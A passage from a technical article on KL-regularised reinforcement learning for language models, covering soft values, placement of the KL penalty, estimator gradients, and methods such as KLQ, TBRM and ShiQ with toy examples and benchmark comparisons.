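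Discarding unfinished responses also changes the soft value. Suppose the reference model finishes in time from a given prefix only 10% of the time, but is always correct when it does. Counting unfinished responses as failures gives a soft value of 0.770 at β = 0.1. Discarding them gives 1, as if every attempt succeeded. Zhang excludes this case by assuming that the training data is complete and not filtered by outcome.

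A cut-off can also be only a pause, for example when training code splits a long episode into segments. The value at the last prefix of a segment should then be that prefix's soft value, because the remaining reward is still to come.

### A reference that changes during training

The formula for the optimal policy is relative to one reference model. If developers periodically replace the reference with the latest model, each round is a new optimisation problem. The log-ratio to the original model is then the sum of the log-ratios from all rounds, each of which is a soft advantage for a different reference.

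In two exact rounds on the toy problem with β = 1, the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.607 and then to 0.790. A's log-ratio is 0.194 in the first round and 0.264 in the second, so the sum is 0.458. Two exact rounds at β = 1 multiply the reference probability of each response by exp(2R), as one round at β = 0.5 does. The sum is therefore twice A's soft advantage at β = 0.5, which is 0.229, and does not equal A's soft advantage in either round.

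This interpretation requires every round to reach its optimum. If the reward or β also changes between rounds, the total corresponds to a combined reward, the sum of R/β over all rounds. Measuring against the wrong reference has a similar effect. If a developer penalises departures from a model already trained on demonstrations, comparing the result with the pretrained model mixes the effects of the reward with those of the demonstrations.

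Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Policy Gradient*, use this additivity to interpret the reference term. If the reference is itself optimal for some earlier reward plus an entropy bonus with the same coefficient β, then KL-regularised training optimises the sum of the earlier reward and the new one. In tests with simulated robots, they trained a policy to move forward, then fine-tuned it with a KL penalty for an additional goal and measured the total reward for both goals. The total rose slightly for a two-legged cheetah, from 5,357 to 5,419, but fell from 5,134 to 3,864 for a hopping robot and from 4,875 to 4,019 for a four-legged one, whose results varied widely between episodes. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results to policies that do not satisfy the assumptions.

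In asynchronous training, worker machines generate responses with older copies of the model while the learner updates a newer one. KLPO uses the copy that generated each response as the reference for that response, so training involves several references at once. Zhang proves that two different references that give every response a positive probability have different optimal policies for the same reward and β. A learner that fits data from several copies therefore reaches a compromise between their optimal policies that depends on how much data came from each copy, even if its network could represent any policy. Numerical differences between the generation and training software can have the same effect, because the same weights then produce slightly different probabilities.

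### A penalty in the reward or in the loss

The soft value subtracts the KL penalty on all later tokens, so a training method must include those penalties in each token's credit. The traditional way is to put the penalty into the reward, which *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes is standard in KL control, the branch of control theory from which the penalty comes. With the token rewards described earlier for PPO, the return from any prefix includes all later penalties.

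The alternative is to leave the reward alone and add a KL estimate for each token to the loss. Tang and Munos found this approach in the published pseudocode for GRPO and in two open-source libraries, TRL and Open Instruct. Besides omitting the effect on later prefixes, it can also give the wrong gradient for the current token, depending on which estimate the code differentiates. Let ρ = π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) for a sampled token a. There are three common estimates:

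- **Plain:** log ρ
- **Variance-reduced:** log ρ + 1/ρ − 1
- **Squared:** (log ρ)²/2

The plain and variance-reduced estimates of the KL are both unbiased. However, changing the policy changes both which tokens it samples and their log-ratios, and differentiating an estimate accounts only for the change in log-ratios. The gradient of the plain estimate averages to zero, so it adds noise without penalising divergence from the reference model. The variance-reduced estimate gives the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π) instead of KL(π ‖ π_ref). The squared estimate is biased, but its gradient is correct for the current token.

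The table gives each version's result on the toy problem at β = 1, assuming exact average gradients and no clipping or reward normalisation. The last column gives the value of the original objective.

| How the penalty enters | Probability of A | Probability of C after A | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the reward | 0.607 | 0.881 | 1.240 |
| Squared estimate in the loss | 0.682 | 0.881 | 1.228 |
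| Variance-reduced estimate in the loss | 0.642 | 0.809 | 1.224 |
| Plain estimate in the loss | approaches 1 | approaches 1 | approaches 0.614 |

The second row isolates the effect of leaving later tokens' KL penalties out of the update for A. A is worth its soft value, 1.434, when the penalty is in the reward. When the squared estimate is in the loss instead, the update for A uses the full average reward after A, 1.762, so the policy chooses A too often. The result still follows a soft formula, but the action value in that formula is the average reward under the current policy, without any future KL penalty.

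The reversed KL in the third row matters more when β is small. At β = 0.1, the probability of D after A is about two in a billion under the correct policy but 2.4% under the reversed penalty. This follows from Tang and Munos's formula for the optimum under the reversed KL, in which probabilities are inversely proportional to a constant minus the reward, rather than exponential in the reward. They add that, for sequences, the per-token version of this gradient does not correspond to any standard divergence between whole-response distributions.

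Their correction multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. It can leave out earlier log-ratios because they contribute zero on average. On average, this gives the same gradient as putting the penalty in the reward. They report that correct gradients make a significant difference when the KL is large, such as when a model learns to imitate another model on its own samples.

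A KL term in the loss can be correct. Brown and colleagues describe a version of PPO whose loss includes the KL penalty on the current token and whose advantages include the penalties on later tokens, so together they cover every token from the current one onward. Similarly, Q* leaves out the current token's KL penalty and V* adds it.

GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation but does not rescale the KL loss, so the effective KL coefficient for a prompt is β times that standard deviation. With rewards of 0 and 1 and large groups, this coefficient is 0.5β at a success rate of 50% and about 0.1β at 1%. It also falls towards 0 as the success rate approaches 100%, so the target changes as the policy improves.

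Evidence that these differences matter in practice is limited. Wang and colleagues compared the corresponding choices for an entropy bonus in PPO. On the simulated cheetah, the average return was 4,994 with the bonus in the reward and 3,291 with an entropy term in the loss that covered only the current step. A version that counted the current step twice scored −115. On the four-legged robot, the first two versions scored almost the same, 3,846 and 3,888. Those two versions used different entropy coefficients, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning might improve the one with the entropy term in the loss.

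### Training without a KL penalty

The formula for the optimal policy divides by β, so it is undefined when β = 0 (no KL penalty). *Aryabhata 2* drops the penalty and the reference model to save memory. *A Comedy of Estimators* cites 2025 work that argues against any KL regularisation, both to save memory and to let the model explore further from its starting point.

Soft values still approach a limit as β falls to 0. For plain text, this limit is the best reward that the reference can reach, as shown earlier. Zhang proves that with random tool outputs, it is the best average reward that any policy could obtain, provided that the reference gives every available action a positive probability. In this limit, optimal choices have an advantage of 0 and only mistakes have a nonzero advantage. In the toy problem, the limiting values are 2 for the prompt, 2 after A and 1 after B, and the advantages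 are 0 for A and C, −1 for B and −2 for D.

For realistic text, even these scores provide little information. When only the final answer earns a reward and there is no KL penalty, a proof that starts with a serious error has the same value as one that starts correctly, provided there is room to write "that was wrong" and start again. With a KL penalty, the need to recover lowers the soft value by roughly β · log(1/p), where p is the probability that the reference model recovers. This reduction allows the soft value to distinguish a good prefix from a bad one that the model could still repair.

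Without a KL penalty, the log-ratio between a tuned model and its starting point can still be computed, but training has no β to convert it into reward. One could choose any positive β and define a reward for which the tuned model is optimal, but this is possible for every model. Ordinary values and advantages remain meaningful because they do not depend on the penalty.

Training can also keep KL regularisation without a frozen reference. Each round of KLPO has a positive β and its own decomposition, without a second model in memory. These decompositions describe separate rounds, so adding them up raises the difficulties of a changing reference.

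How much a fixed reference helps also varies. When Wang and colleagues removed the reference term but kept an entropy bonus in one comparison, the simulated cheetah lost its original skill, and its reward for running forward fell from 5,897 to −1,150. The four-legged robot's reward for moving forward fell from 4,581 to 726 without the reference term, but to 369 with a KL penalty. That penalty's coefficient was only 0.0001, probably too small to preserve the original behaviour.

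### Tokens, words and reasoning steps

The unit of choice in the derivation can be a token, a word, a line of a proof or a paragraph, as long as the text so far determines where each unit ends. By the KL chain rule, the KL for a merged unit is the KL for its first token plus the expected KL for the later tokens, so merging leaves the total penalty unchanged. The soft value at any remaining boundary also stays the same, because it depends only on the average of exp(R/β) over completions, and the probabilities of completions do not depend on how they are divided.

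Treating the two tokens of the toy problem as one unit leaves V*(x) at 1.240. The soft advantage of AC as a unit is 0.760, the sum of 0.194 for A and 0.566 for C. There is no longer a value after A, because A no longer ends a unit. Tilting by average reward, however, gives results that depend on the unit. AC has a probability of 0.440 when the tilt is applied token by token and 0.534 when AC is one unit, because the tilt accounts for the value of choosing well only within a unit. Discounts and length averages also depend on the unit. A discount of 0.99 per token is about 0.82 per 20-token step.

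A tokeniser can often produce the same text in several ways, for example by writing "cat" as one token or as "c" followed by "at". The chain rule separates the two kinds of change:

KL over token strings = KL over texts + average KL over spellings of each text

A spelling is a division of the text into tokens. If the reward depends only on the text, the optimal policy keeps the reference's proportions among spellings of the same complete response, so the last term is zero. A trained policy might change these proportions. Suppose the reference gives one spelling of a complete response a probability of 30% and another 10%, and the tuned policy reverses these. The text is as likely as before, but the log-ratios of the two spellings are −1.10 and +1.10. The change adds 0.22β to the penalty without increasing the reward.

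The soft value of unfinished text can also depend on how it is split into tokens, because the reference model may continue differently after "cat" as one token than after "c" and "at". The combined value of the text is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(V*/β) over its tokenisations, weighted by their reference probabilities given the text.

Agents face a similar problem when different outputs trigger the same action. Mu and colleagues give the example of a JSON object and a function-call string that issue the same database query. They define an action's probability, under both the policy and the reference model, as the total probability of all outputs that trigger it. Suppose one action has two outputs with reference probabilities of 0.2 each, and another has a single output with a reference probability of 0.4. If the actions are equally valuable, the optimal policy chooses them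 equally often, although comparing individual outputs would make the second look twice as likely. Merging outputs this way is exact only if everything that follows depends on the action and not on how the agent wrote it.

Adding a new compound action differs from merging existing ones. In one experiment, Mu and colleagues let a web agent perform two clicks in a single decision. This slightly raised the best achievable value of the objective but increased the trained model's shortfall from that optimum by about ten times as much. As a result, the model performed worse until it had trained with the new actions.

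A change that leaves the decision problem intact can still disrupt a trained model. Mu and colleagues reversed the order of the fields in the agent's description of a web page without changing their contents, the available actions, the rewards or the reference policy's action probabilities. Every optimal decision stayed the same, but the model's preferred action changed in 52% of states, and its success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%.

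## Learning token values from sequence rewards

One way to train a model with the formula for the optimal policy is to compute both sides for a given response and adjust the model to reduce the difference. Methods that do this differ in whether they measure one difference per response or one per token, and in how they obtain the soft values, because the reward of a single response is not enough to determine them.

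### One error per response or one per token

Write g_t for the log-ratio that the model in training, π_θ, gives to token t:

g_t = log(π_θ(y_t|s_t) / π_ref(y_t|s_t))

If π_θ is the optimal policy, the soft advantages from any prefix to the end of the response add up to the reward minus that prefix's soft value. Rearranging gives

V*(s_t) = R(x, y) − β(g_t + g_{t+1} + … + g_T)

The right side is the same for every completion of the prefix. In the toy problem (β = 1, rewards of 2 for AC, 0 for AD and 1 for BC and BD), completing A with C gives 2 − 0.566 = 1.434, and completing it with D gives 0 + 1.434 = 1.434.

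The equation also holds regardless of which policy wrote the completion. Ordinary values are averages over one policy's completions, so estimating them from another policy's text usually means reweighting the text by probability ratios, which can be very noisy. In *ShiQ*, Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) credit Nachum and colleagues (2017) with pioneering this way of avoiding the reweighting, called path consistency learning. The method trains a policy and a value function together until the equation holds along the observed paths.

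For text, there are two basic losses:

L_seq = E[(R(x, y) − β Σ_t g_t − V(x))²]

L_tok = E[Σ_t (r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) − β g_t)²]

Here r_t is the reward at token t, V is the current estimate of the soft value, and a finished response has a value of 0. The averages are over a dataset of responses. The sequence loss L_seq needs a value only for the prompt, while the token loss L_tok needs one for every prefix.

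The token errors along a response add up to its sequence error because the intermediate values cancel. If every token error is zero, the sequence error is therefore zero too. In the other direction, suppose the sequence error is zero for every response that the reference can generate. Then

π_θ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp((R(x, y) − V(x))/β)

Because these probabilities must sum to 1, V(x) must equal V*(x), so π_θ is the tilted distribution. Both losses therefore have the same optimal policy.

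### What each loss teaches a token

Suppose training on the toy problem starts at the reference policy, so all log-ratios are 0, and the exact soft values are given and held fixed. The table lists the error that multiplies each token's gradient. A positive error raises the token's probability.

| Response | Sequence loss | Token loss |
|---|---|---|
| AC | 0.760 for A, 0.760 for C | 0.194 for A, 0.566 for C |
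| AD | −1.240 for A, −1.240 for D | 0.194 for A, −1.434 for D |
| BC or BD | −0.240 for both tokens | −0.240 for B, 0 for the next token |

Under the sequence loss, every token in a response shares the same error. If the dataset contains all four responses equally often, the errors for A and B both average −0.240, so the first update leaves A's probability at 50%, whereas the token loss raises it immediately. Later, once C and D have reached their correct log-ratios of 0.566 and −1.434, the remaining error under the sequence loss is 0.194 in both AC and AD, and correcting it requires raising A.

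But the token loss could do this only because we supplied the soft values. In practice, they have to be learned as well. If all values start at 0, only the last token of each response has a nonzero error. Clavier and colleagues point out that this information then travels back one token per update, so a response of 1,000 tokens needs about 1,000 updates before its first token learns anything. (They describe a model with a separate parameter for every prefix and token, and say that neural networks behave similarly.)

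Their remedy is to compare every prefix with the end of the response directly:

L_path = E[Σ_t (R(x, y) − β Σ_{k≥t} g_k − V(s_t))²]

The reward now reaches every token in a single update, but later tokens appear in more of the squared terms. In a 1,000-token response, the last token's log-ratio appears in all 1,000 terms and the first token's in only one. If the current model wrote the responses and the values are held fixed, the average gradient at token t is t times its gradient under the sequence loss. In the toy problem, the path loss therefore pushes C and D apart twice as hard as the sequence loss does at the first update, and still leaves A at 50%. Computing an error at every token does not by itself give us more information about which token deserves credit.

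That information has to come from comparing different continuations of the same prefix. Suppose the soft value of the prompt is known and the dataset contains AC but no other response. Any log-ratios for A and C that add up to 0.760 then satisfy both losses, because the learned value of A can adjust to fit. If AD is added, the log-ratios of C and D must differ by 2 and the probabilities after A must sum to 1, so the log-ratio of A can only be 0.194. Two long responses to a real prompt usually diverge within a few words, so most prefixes have only one observed continuation. The division of credit then depends on how the network generalises from other text, as it does in DPO.

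### When the regression is a policy gradient

If the current model has just written the responses, reducing the sequence loss is the same as following the policy gradient. With V(x) held fixed, the average gradient of the loss is

−2β E_{y∼π_θ}[(R(x, y) − β Σ_t g_t − V(x)) ∇log π_θ(y|x)] = −2β ∇J(π_θ)

V(x) drops out because it is the same for every response to the prompt. This leaves the gradient of the KL-regularised objective, with the KL penalty in the reward. So a regression step and a policy-gradient step change the model in the same direction on average. After that step, the responses come from a slightly older version of the model, and the two methods' updates can differ.

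Schulman and colleagues published the general result in 2017. Brown and colleagues report that Schulman's group writes the action value as a log-ratio plus a state value, and shows that a gradient step on the action-value loss combines a policy-gradient step with a step that trains the state value. The equivalence requires new samples after every step.

Brown and colleagues build an algorithm called KLQ (KL-regularised Q-learning) on the same parametrisation:

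Q_θ(s, a) = β log(π_θ(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) + V_θ(s)

The policy starts as a copy of the reference. V_θ is a small output layer added to the policy network and initialised at random. In each round, the policy generates a batch of responses and the program computes a target for every token. The program then makes several passes through the batch to reduce the squared difference between Q_θ and the targets.

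Each target is the current Q_θ plus the one-step errors r_t + V_θ(s_{t+1}) − Q_θ(s_t, y_t) from that token onwards, with an error k tokens later multiplied by λ^k. At λ = 0, the target is the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next prefix. At λ = 1, it is the final reward minus the KL penalties on all later tokens, so the error is the same as in the path loss. Unlike the path loss, KLQ treats the target as a constant, so each log-ratio is adjusted only through its own squared term and late tokens do not get extra weight.

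For λ = 1 and error e_t, the gradient at one token is

−2e_t (β ∇log π_θ(y_t|s_t) + ∇V_θ(s_t))

The first term trains the policy and the second trains the value estimate. Their relative weight depends on the KL coefficient β, so a small β also gives the policy term a small share of the update. PPO has a separate setting for this balance.

Brown and colleagues also prove that KLQ is equivalent to a modified PPO. Their theorem replaces the full errors with a fraction α of them and assumes that each round minimises the loss exactly. The resulting policy maximises PPO's estimated advantage minus two penalties, one for moving away from the reference and one for moving away from the previous policy. The second penalty has weight β(1 − α)/α. In all their experiments α is 1, so this weight is zero and the KLQ they tested corresponds to a PPO without the second penalty. The PPO they compare it with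 uses clipping to keep successive policies close together, so the theorem does not predict that the two tested algorithms will behave alike.

KLQ and PPO did behave much alike in experiments that used Pythia-1B, a 2023 model, to summarise Reddit posts and write the last reply in a dialogue. Each run covered 75,000 responses and took about five hours on four A100 processors. The two methods reached similar final rewards with the same computation per update, though KLQ sometimes lagged in dialogue. Varying β also gave similar trade-offs between reward and KL. KLQ's result is somewhat more impressive because the settings came from a PPO implementation and had been tuned for PPO.

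When GPT-4o mini compared the final responses, KLQ won more often at every KL coefficient tested on both tasks. But each comparison used only 32 prompts, with 64 verdicts because GPT-4o mini judged each pair of responses in both orders to control for order. Brown and colleagues suggest that KLQ's better-founded treatment of the KL penalty may explain the preference. They call their experiments preliminary, and because the rewards were similar, it is hard to say what the judge preferred about KLQ's responses.

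### Finding the soft value of the prompt

The sequence loss avoids the need for values at every prefix, but it still contains V(x). For a given policy, the best choice of V(x) is the average over responses of

u(y) = R(x, y) − β Σ_t g_t

Substituting this average gives the variance of u among responses to the same prompt. At the optimum, u is the same for all of these responses, so the variance is zero. Most ways of handling V(x) amount to estimating this variance or its average.

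Contrastive Policy Gradient (CoPG; Flet-Berliac et al., 2024) minimises the squared difference between the values of u for two responses to the same prompt, so V(x) cancels. If the responses are independent, the squared difference is on average twice the variance of u. DPO removes V(x) by the same subtraction but learns from people's choices between responses, while CoPG needs a numerical reward for each response.

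With more than two responses per prompt, one can subtract the group's average. The response-level version of Zhang's KLPO uses this approach. Because its reference is the policy that generated the data, the average of u is the mean reward plus β times the KL divergence of that policy from the model being trained. Estimating this average requires several responses per prompt but no critic.

Methods that use one response per prompt must learn V(x) across prompts. Direct Reward Optimization (DRO), from Richemond and colleagues, trains a separate value network alongside the policy. According to Clavier and colleagues, the DRO paper found that sharing parameters between the two hurt results, so the method uses a lot of memory. A value network trained in advance on the reference policy's rewards, as in Q♯, could also supply V(x).

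ShiQ and a method called Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization (TBRM) get the value from the language model itself. They store it in the free constant of the logits at each prefix. Let v_θ(s) be the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits at prefix s. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, set V(x) = β v_θ(x) and minimise the sequence loss. ShiQ minimises the path loss with

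V(s) = β(v_θ(s) − v_ref(s))

Subtracting v_ref matters at the start of training. If every reward is zero, the reference policy is already optimal. Without v_ref, the loss is still positive in this case because the reference's logits were never trained to contain soft values, and the resulting updates can make the policy worse. Subtracting v_ref correctly sets all the initial values to 0. Clavier and colleagues derive the correction as potential-based shaping with −βv_ref as the potential. In their dialogue experiments, leaving it out raised the initial loss and led to worse results.

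Storing values in the logits removes the need for a separate value network, but the required constants can be very large. Suppose a correct answer has a reward of 1, the reference succeeds half the time, and β is 0.002, the setting used by Yuan and colleagues. Then V*(x)/β is 499.3, so the exact solution requires v_θ(x) to be about 499. It is hard to shift the logits at the prompt this far without also changing the logits at other prefixes, because the same weights produce them all. A model that has trained for a few hundred steps may well be far from this solution.

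With fresh responses, a wrong V(x) adds noise to the policy's update but does not change its average direction, as the gradient formula above shows. With old responses, it also changes the average direction. If V(x) is far too low, almost every rewarded response in the dataset has a large positive error, so the model learns to imitate them, including those that the optimal policy would make less likely.

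A small project is consistent with this concern. In *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, Lianfa Li (October 2026) trained a Qwen2.5-0.5B model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Plain TBRM's loss oscillated without a clear downward trend. Subtracting the average error of the other responses in the group from each response's error made the loss fall steadily. This subtraction removes V(x) exactly, since all responses in a group share the prompt. The final loss gave 80–99% of its weight to these group-relative errors and the rest to the original ones.

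| Method | Correct with 1 attempt | Correct within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 33% | 76% |
| RLOO | 51% | 74% |
| Plain TBRM | 55% | 74% |
| TBRM with group subtraction, 100 steps | 56% | 78% |
| TBRM with group subtraction, 150 steps | 46% | 84% |

RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) is a policy-gradient method that compares each response's reward with the average of the others in its group. Li reports the 84% as a 10-point gain over RLOO, but the same model solved fewer puzzles than RLOO on the first attempt. With fresh responses, the gradient of the group-subtracted loss points in the same direction as RLOO's when the KL penalty is in the reward, so any difference between the two must come from the small remaining weight on the original errors, the treatment of the KL penalty or other training settings, rather than from learning token values.

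### Comparisons with PPO and GRPO

Yuan and colleagues provide the main comparison of TBRM with PPO and GRPO, the standard methods for reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on about 17,400 competition problems with integer answers, using batches of 128 prompts and responses of up to 2,048 tokens. They generated one response per prompt for PPO and four for GRPO, and tested TBRM with both one and four. All runs used the same number of training steps. The table gives the average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the separate benchmark results.

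| Method | Responses per prompt | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.8% | 25.8% |
| PPO | 1 | 32.9% | 41.9% |
| TBRM | 1 | 33.8% | 42.9% |
| GRPO | 4 | 34.6% | 44.1% |
| TBRM | 4 | 35.3% | 45.4% |

TBRM is ahead by about one percentage point in each matched comparison. That lead is small compared with the gain from training at all, and the results do not include the variation between repeated training runs. TBRM also doesn't lead on every benchmark. PPO scored 25.4% on AIME 2024 with the 7B model, against 24.1% for one-response TBRM, and GRPO did better than four-response TBRM on two of the six benchmarks with the 1.5B model.

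TBRM's resource savings are clearer. With one response per prompt on the 7B model, it used a third less GPU memory than PPO and ran about 1.3 times as fast, because it has no critic. Also with one response, it ran 3.1 times as fast as GRPO with four, but its average accuracy was 1.3 points lower. When both used four responses, TBRM and GRPO needed similar resources, as expected, since neither has a critic.

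These experiments provide less evidence about value-based learning than the paper's framing suggests. Yuan and colleagues present TBRM as an alternative to policy-gradient methods and say it can learn from any data. In their experiments, however, they sampled a new batch from the current model at every step and updated the model on that batch. For the first update on a fresh batch, the average gradient is the policy gradient with the KL penalty in the reward, plus a term that trains V(x). The experiments therefore mostly compare this simpler policy gradient with PPO, which uses a critic and clipping, and with GRPO, which uses normalisation. The results are useful evidence that mathematical reasoning may not need these additions, at least for models of this size and fairly short responses.

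It also does not test a denser training signal, because TBRM uses one error per response, as GRPO uses one advantage per response. Yuan and colleagues say that credit assignment takes place within the learning procedure. This is true at the exact solution, where each token's log-ratio is its soft advantage, but it is also true of any method that reaches the KL-regularised optimum, including PPO with the KL penalty in the reward.

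### Isolating the token-level errors

Clavier and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether computing an error at every token helps. They trained ShiQ alongside a version that keeps only the error for the whole response and drops the errors that start from later prefixes. The rest of the loss is the same, including the use of logits to store V(x).

The models had 7 billion parameters and trained for one pass on Anthropic's datasets of helpful and harmless dialogue. The responses came from the datasets, and a reward model scored them. The version with one error per response performed as well as full ShiQ. A version with the one-step token loss did not carry the reward back through the response, as the theory predicts.

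Comparisons of the full method with other methods fit this finding. On the dialogue data, ShiQ matched CoPG in both reward and KL, although CoPG has one error per pair of responses and none for individual tokens. Results were similar on UltraFeedback, another preference dataset. ShiQ had the advantage of not needing two responses to the same prompt. DPO and DRO reached a narrower range of rewards on the dialogue data, but the DRO baseline replaced the separate value network with a variance term, so it was not the original actor-critic method.

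ShiQ did outperform CoPG and a multi-turn form of DPO on BFCL-V3, where a model carries out a task over several turns of function calls and can earn a reward in each turn. Clavier and colleagues attribute this to ShiQ's information about where the rewards occur. Here too, the simpler version did as well as full ShiQ. It used one error starting from each turn, so the experiment suggests that errors per turn can help but errors per token add nothing more. The dataset had 200 tasks, 40 of which were for testing.

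The same distinction appears in a 5-by-5 grid world where an agent moves towards a goal in one corner. When the only reward was 7 points at the goal, ShiQ, CoPG and DPO all learned to reach it. When 4 of those points were moved to another square, only ShiQ consistently collected them as well. CoPG and DPO did not receive the separate rewards. This result supports using intermediate rewards when they exist, which is different from extracting token-level credit from a single reward at the end.

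KLQ's experiments can't settle the question either, because both KLQ and PPO estimate values at every token. Brown and colleagues found signs that relying partly on the estimated values of later prefixes worked better than using only the final reward. This is some evidence for learning values within a response, but it concerns the noise in one algorithm's targets, and the comparison does not include a version without token values.

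### Learning from old responses

The strongest theoretical argument for these losses is that they do not require responses from the current model. Generating text takes a lot of compute, and training repeatedly on stored responses would avoid much of it. The zero-loss solution is the same whichever policy produced the responses, as long as every response that the reference model can generate has some chance of appearing in the data.

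With limited data, what matters is how well the stored responses cover the policies that training might produce. Yuan and colleagues bound TBRM's shortfall from the optimum by, up to logarithmic factors,

√(H · C · (β² ε + H² d/n))

where H is the response length, n the number of responses, d a measure of the model's complexity, and ε how far training stopped from the minimum loss. C measures the mismatch between the data and the policies that the model can represent. The theorem also assumes that some setting of the model's weights gives the exact soft action values.

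Yuan and colleagues emphasise that C depends on the mismatch between policies at individual steps (how often each policy visits a given state and takes a given action there) rather than on the ratio between the probabilities of whole responses, which can grow exponentially with length. This is a real improvement for many decision processes, because different paths can lead to the same state. It helps much less for text, because a state contains all the tokens so far, and the probability of reaching the last state and choosing the last token is therefore the probability of the entire response.

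For example, suppose a policy differs only slightly from the data policy at each token, so that the ratio of its probability to the data policy's, averaged over its own choices, is 1.01 at every prefix. Over 1,000 tokens, these averages multiply to about 21,000, and C is at least that large. The theorem therefore does not remove the difficulty of long responses. Training on old responses may still work, because the bound covers the worst case and networks generalise between similar prefixes.

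The experiments provide little evidence on whether reusing old data helps. KLQ and TBRM both generated new responses throughout training. Brown and colleagues chose not to reuse old responses because text generation was not what limited their training, and they propose reusing them in future work. ShiQ trained entirely on stored responses, which shows that this can work, but it was compared only with other offline methods, not with PPO or GRPO.

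Several related methods also learn from stored text but are more complex. Clavier and colleagues describe Direct Q-function Optimization (DQO), from Ji and colleagues (2024), as training both a policy and a value network, with importance weights that can make the updates noisy. Yuan and colleagues place DQO in the same family as path consistency learning and OREO, an offline method for reasoning. Q-SFT, from Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024), avoids a value network by treating the model's token probabilities, rather than its logits, as action values and training them with a loss similar to that of supervised fine-tuning. According to Clavier and colleagues, Q-SFT still needs an extra copy of the network for its targets and must run the reference model during generation. They add that its theory does not guarantee the KL-regularised optimum, even with perfect training.

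Responses can also be reused without a value-based loss. *RePO* (2025) extends GRPO with a buffer of earlier responses and computes advantages separately for old and new ones. With eight old and eight new responses per prompt on Qwen3-1.7B, it increased computation by 15% and the number of effective optimisation steps by 48%. A fair test of soft values' claimed advantage would therefore compare the losses on the same stored responses and include RePO as a baseline. The closest comparison is between ShiQ and CoPG on dialogue, where both learned from the same datasets and tied.

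## Whether a trained model's log-ratios show which tokens mattered

At the optimum, a token's log-ratio times β is its soft advantage. A trained model learns from a tiny sample of the possible responses and never quite reaches the optimum. Its log-ratios times β may therefore differ considerably from the tokens' soft advantages, even when their sums rank whole responses well.

### Two policies that fit the same data

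Suppose we train a policy on the toy problem with DPO, but people only compare AC with BD. These responses have rewards of 2 and 1, so with β = 1 the loss is at its minimum whenever the summed log-ratio of AC exceeds that of BD by 1. One policy achieves this by changing only the first token's probabilities. It picks A with probability 0.731 (odds of e to 1) and leaves the second choice even. Another policy leaves the first choice even but picks C after A with probability 0.8 and D after B with probability 0.294.

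| Log-ratio | First-token policy | Second-token policy | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.380 | 0 | 0.194 |
| C after A | 0 | 0.470 | 0.566 |
| B | −0.620 | 0 | −0.240 |
| D after B | 0 | −0.530 | 0 |
| AC minus BD | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three policies fit the comparison perfectly. The first assigns all the credit for AC to A, and the second assigns it all to C. The first policy is also worse than no training. Its objective value is 0.889, compared with 1 for the reference, because it makes AD more likely along with AC. The second policy scores 1.160, and the optimum is 1.240.

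If people's exact preference probabilities were known, two more comparisons, AC with AD and BC with BD, would be enough to determine the log-ratios. The three comparisons together link all four responses, so they fix every difference in log-ratio between responses. The log-ratios themselves then follow because the probabilities must sum to 1. In general, N possible responses need at least N − 1 comparisons that link them all, which is too many to collect for text.

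Zhang proves the corresponding result for regression on rewards. For deterministic text generation with a terminal reward, a policy with zero loss has log-ratios equal to the soft advantages divided by β, provided that the loss uses the exact soft values and two further conditions hold:

- **Coverage:** every response that the reference can generate has some chance of appearing in the training data.
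- **Realisability:** some setting of the model's weights gives exactly the optimal policy.

The comparison of AC with BD fails the first condition. Suppose the second fails because a network must give C the same probability after A as after B. The best policy it can represent chooses A 64% of the time and C 78% of the time. D then has a log-ratio of −0.83 after B, even though choosing D instead of C there does not change the reward.

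Zhang adds that the theorem describes an exact fit and not what training a neural network will produce.

### Soft advantage and the effect on success

When people ask which token mattered, they often want to know how much a token changed the chance of success, given the policy that generates the remaining tokens. This is the ordinary advantage, which we can estimate by sampling completions from just before and just after the token. Even an exact soft advantage may not answer that question.

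The two can give very different sizes for a mistake. Suppose correct answers get reward 1, wrong answers get 0, and β = 0.1. One mistake lowers the reference model's success rate from 90% to 50%, and another lowers it from 2% to 1%.

| Mistake | Loss in success under the reference | Soft advantage | Loss in success under the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 50% | 40 points | −0.059 | 0.004 points |
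| 2% to 1% | 1 point | −0.069 | 0.23 points |

The soft advantage of the second mistake is slightly more negative, although the mistake lowers the reference policy's success rate by only one percentage point. The soft advantage includes the KL penalty for recovering, which depends on the ratio of the success rates. Neither mistake has much effect under the optimal policy, because that policy almost always recovers. So a log-ratio near zero does not show that a token was harmless for the model that generated it.

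### An altered summary

The best-known evidence that trained log-ratios locate errors is a figure in *From r to Q*. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. A correct summary of one post, about a job interview, said that the writer had been offered a salary of 38k for an entry-level position. They changed the salary to 250k and the job to a management position, and coloured each token by β times its log-ratio.

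The wrong salary and the wrong position stood out, while the other tokens kept similar scores. The second error was visible even though it came after the first. Rafailov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model might combine what it learned from different training examples, since the two errors need not have appeared together in any training comparison. They call the evidence qualitative and ask for larger studies.

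The example cannot rule out a simpler explanation. Both errors are surprising given the post, and any policy that concentrates probability on likely tokens has very negative log-ratios for surprising ones. For example, a policy could just square the reference's next-token probabilities and renormalise. If the reference gives two tokens probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, the rare token then gets a log-ratio of −6.9, whether or not it is an error. A better test would also insert details that are surprising but correct.

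### Step rewards from outcome labels

Mathematical reasoning is a larger test. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model scores only the whole solution. Labelling the steps for a process reward model takes a lot of work. Math-Shepherd, a common method, samples completions from each step and checks how many reach the right answer. With ten steps and eight completions per step, this takes 80 completions for each problem.

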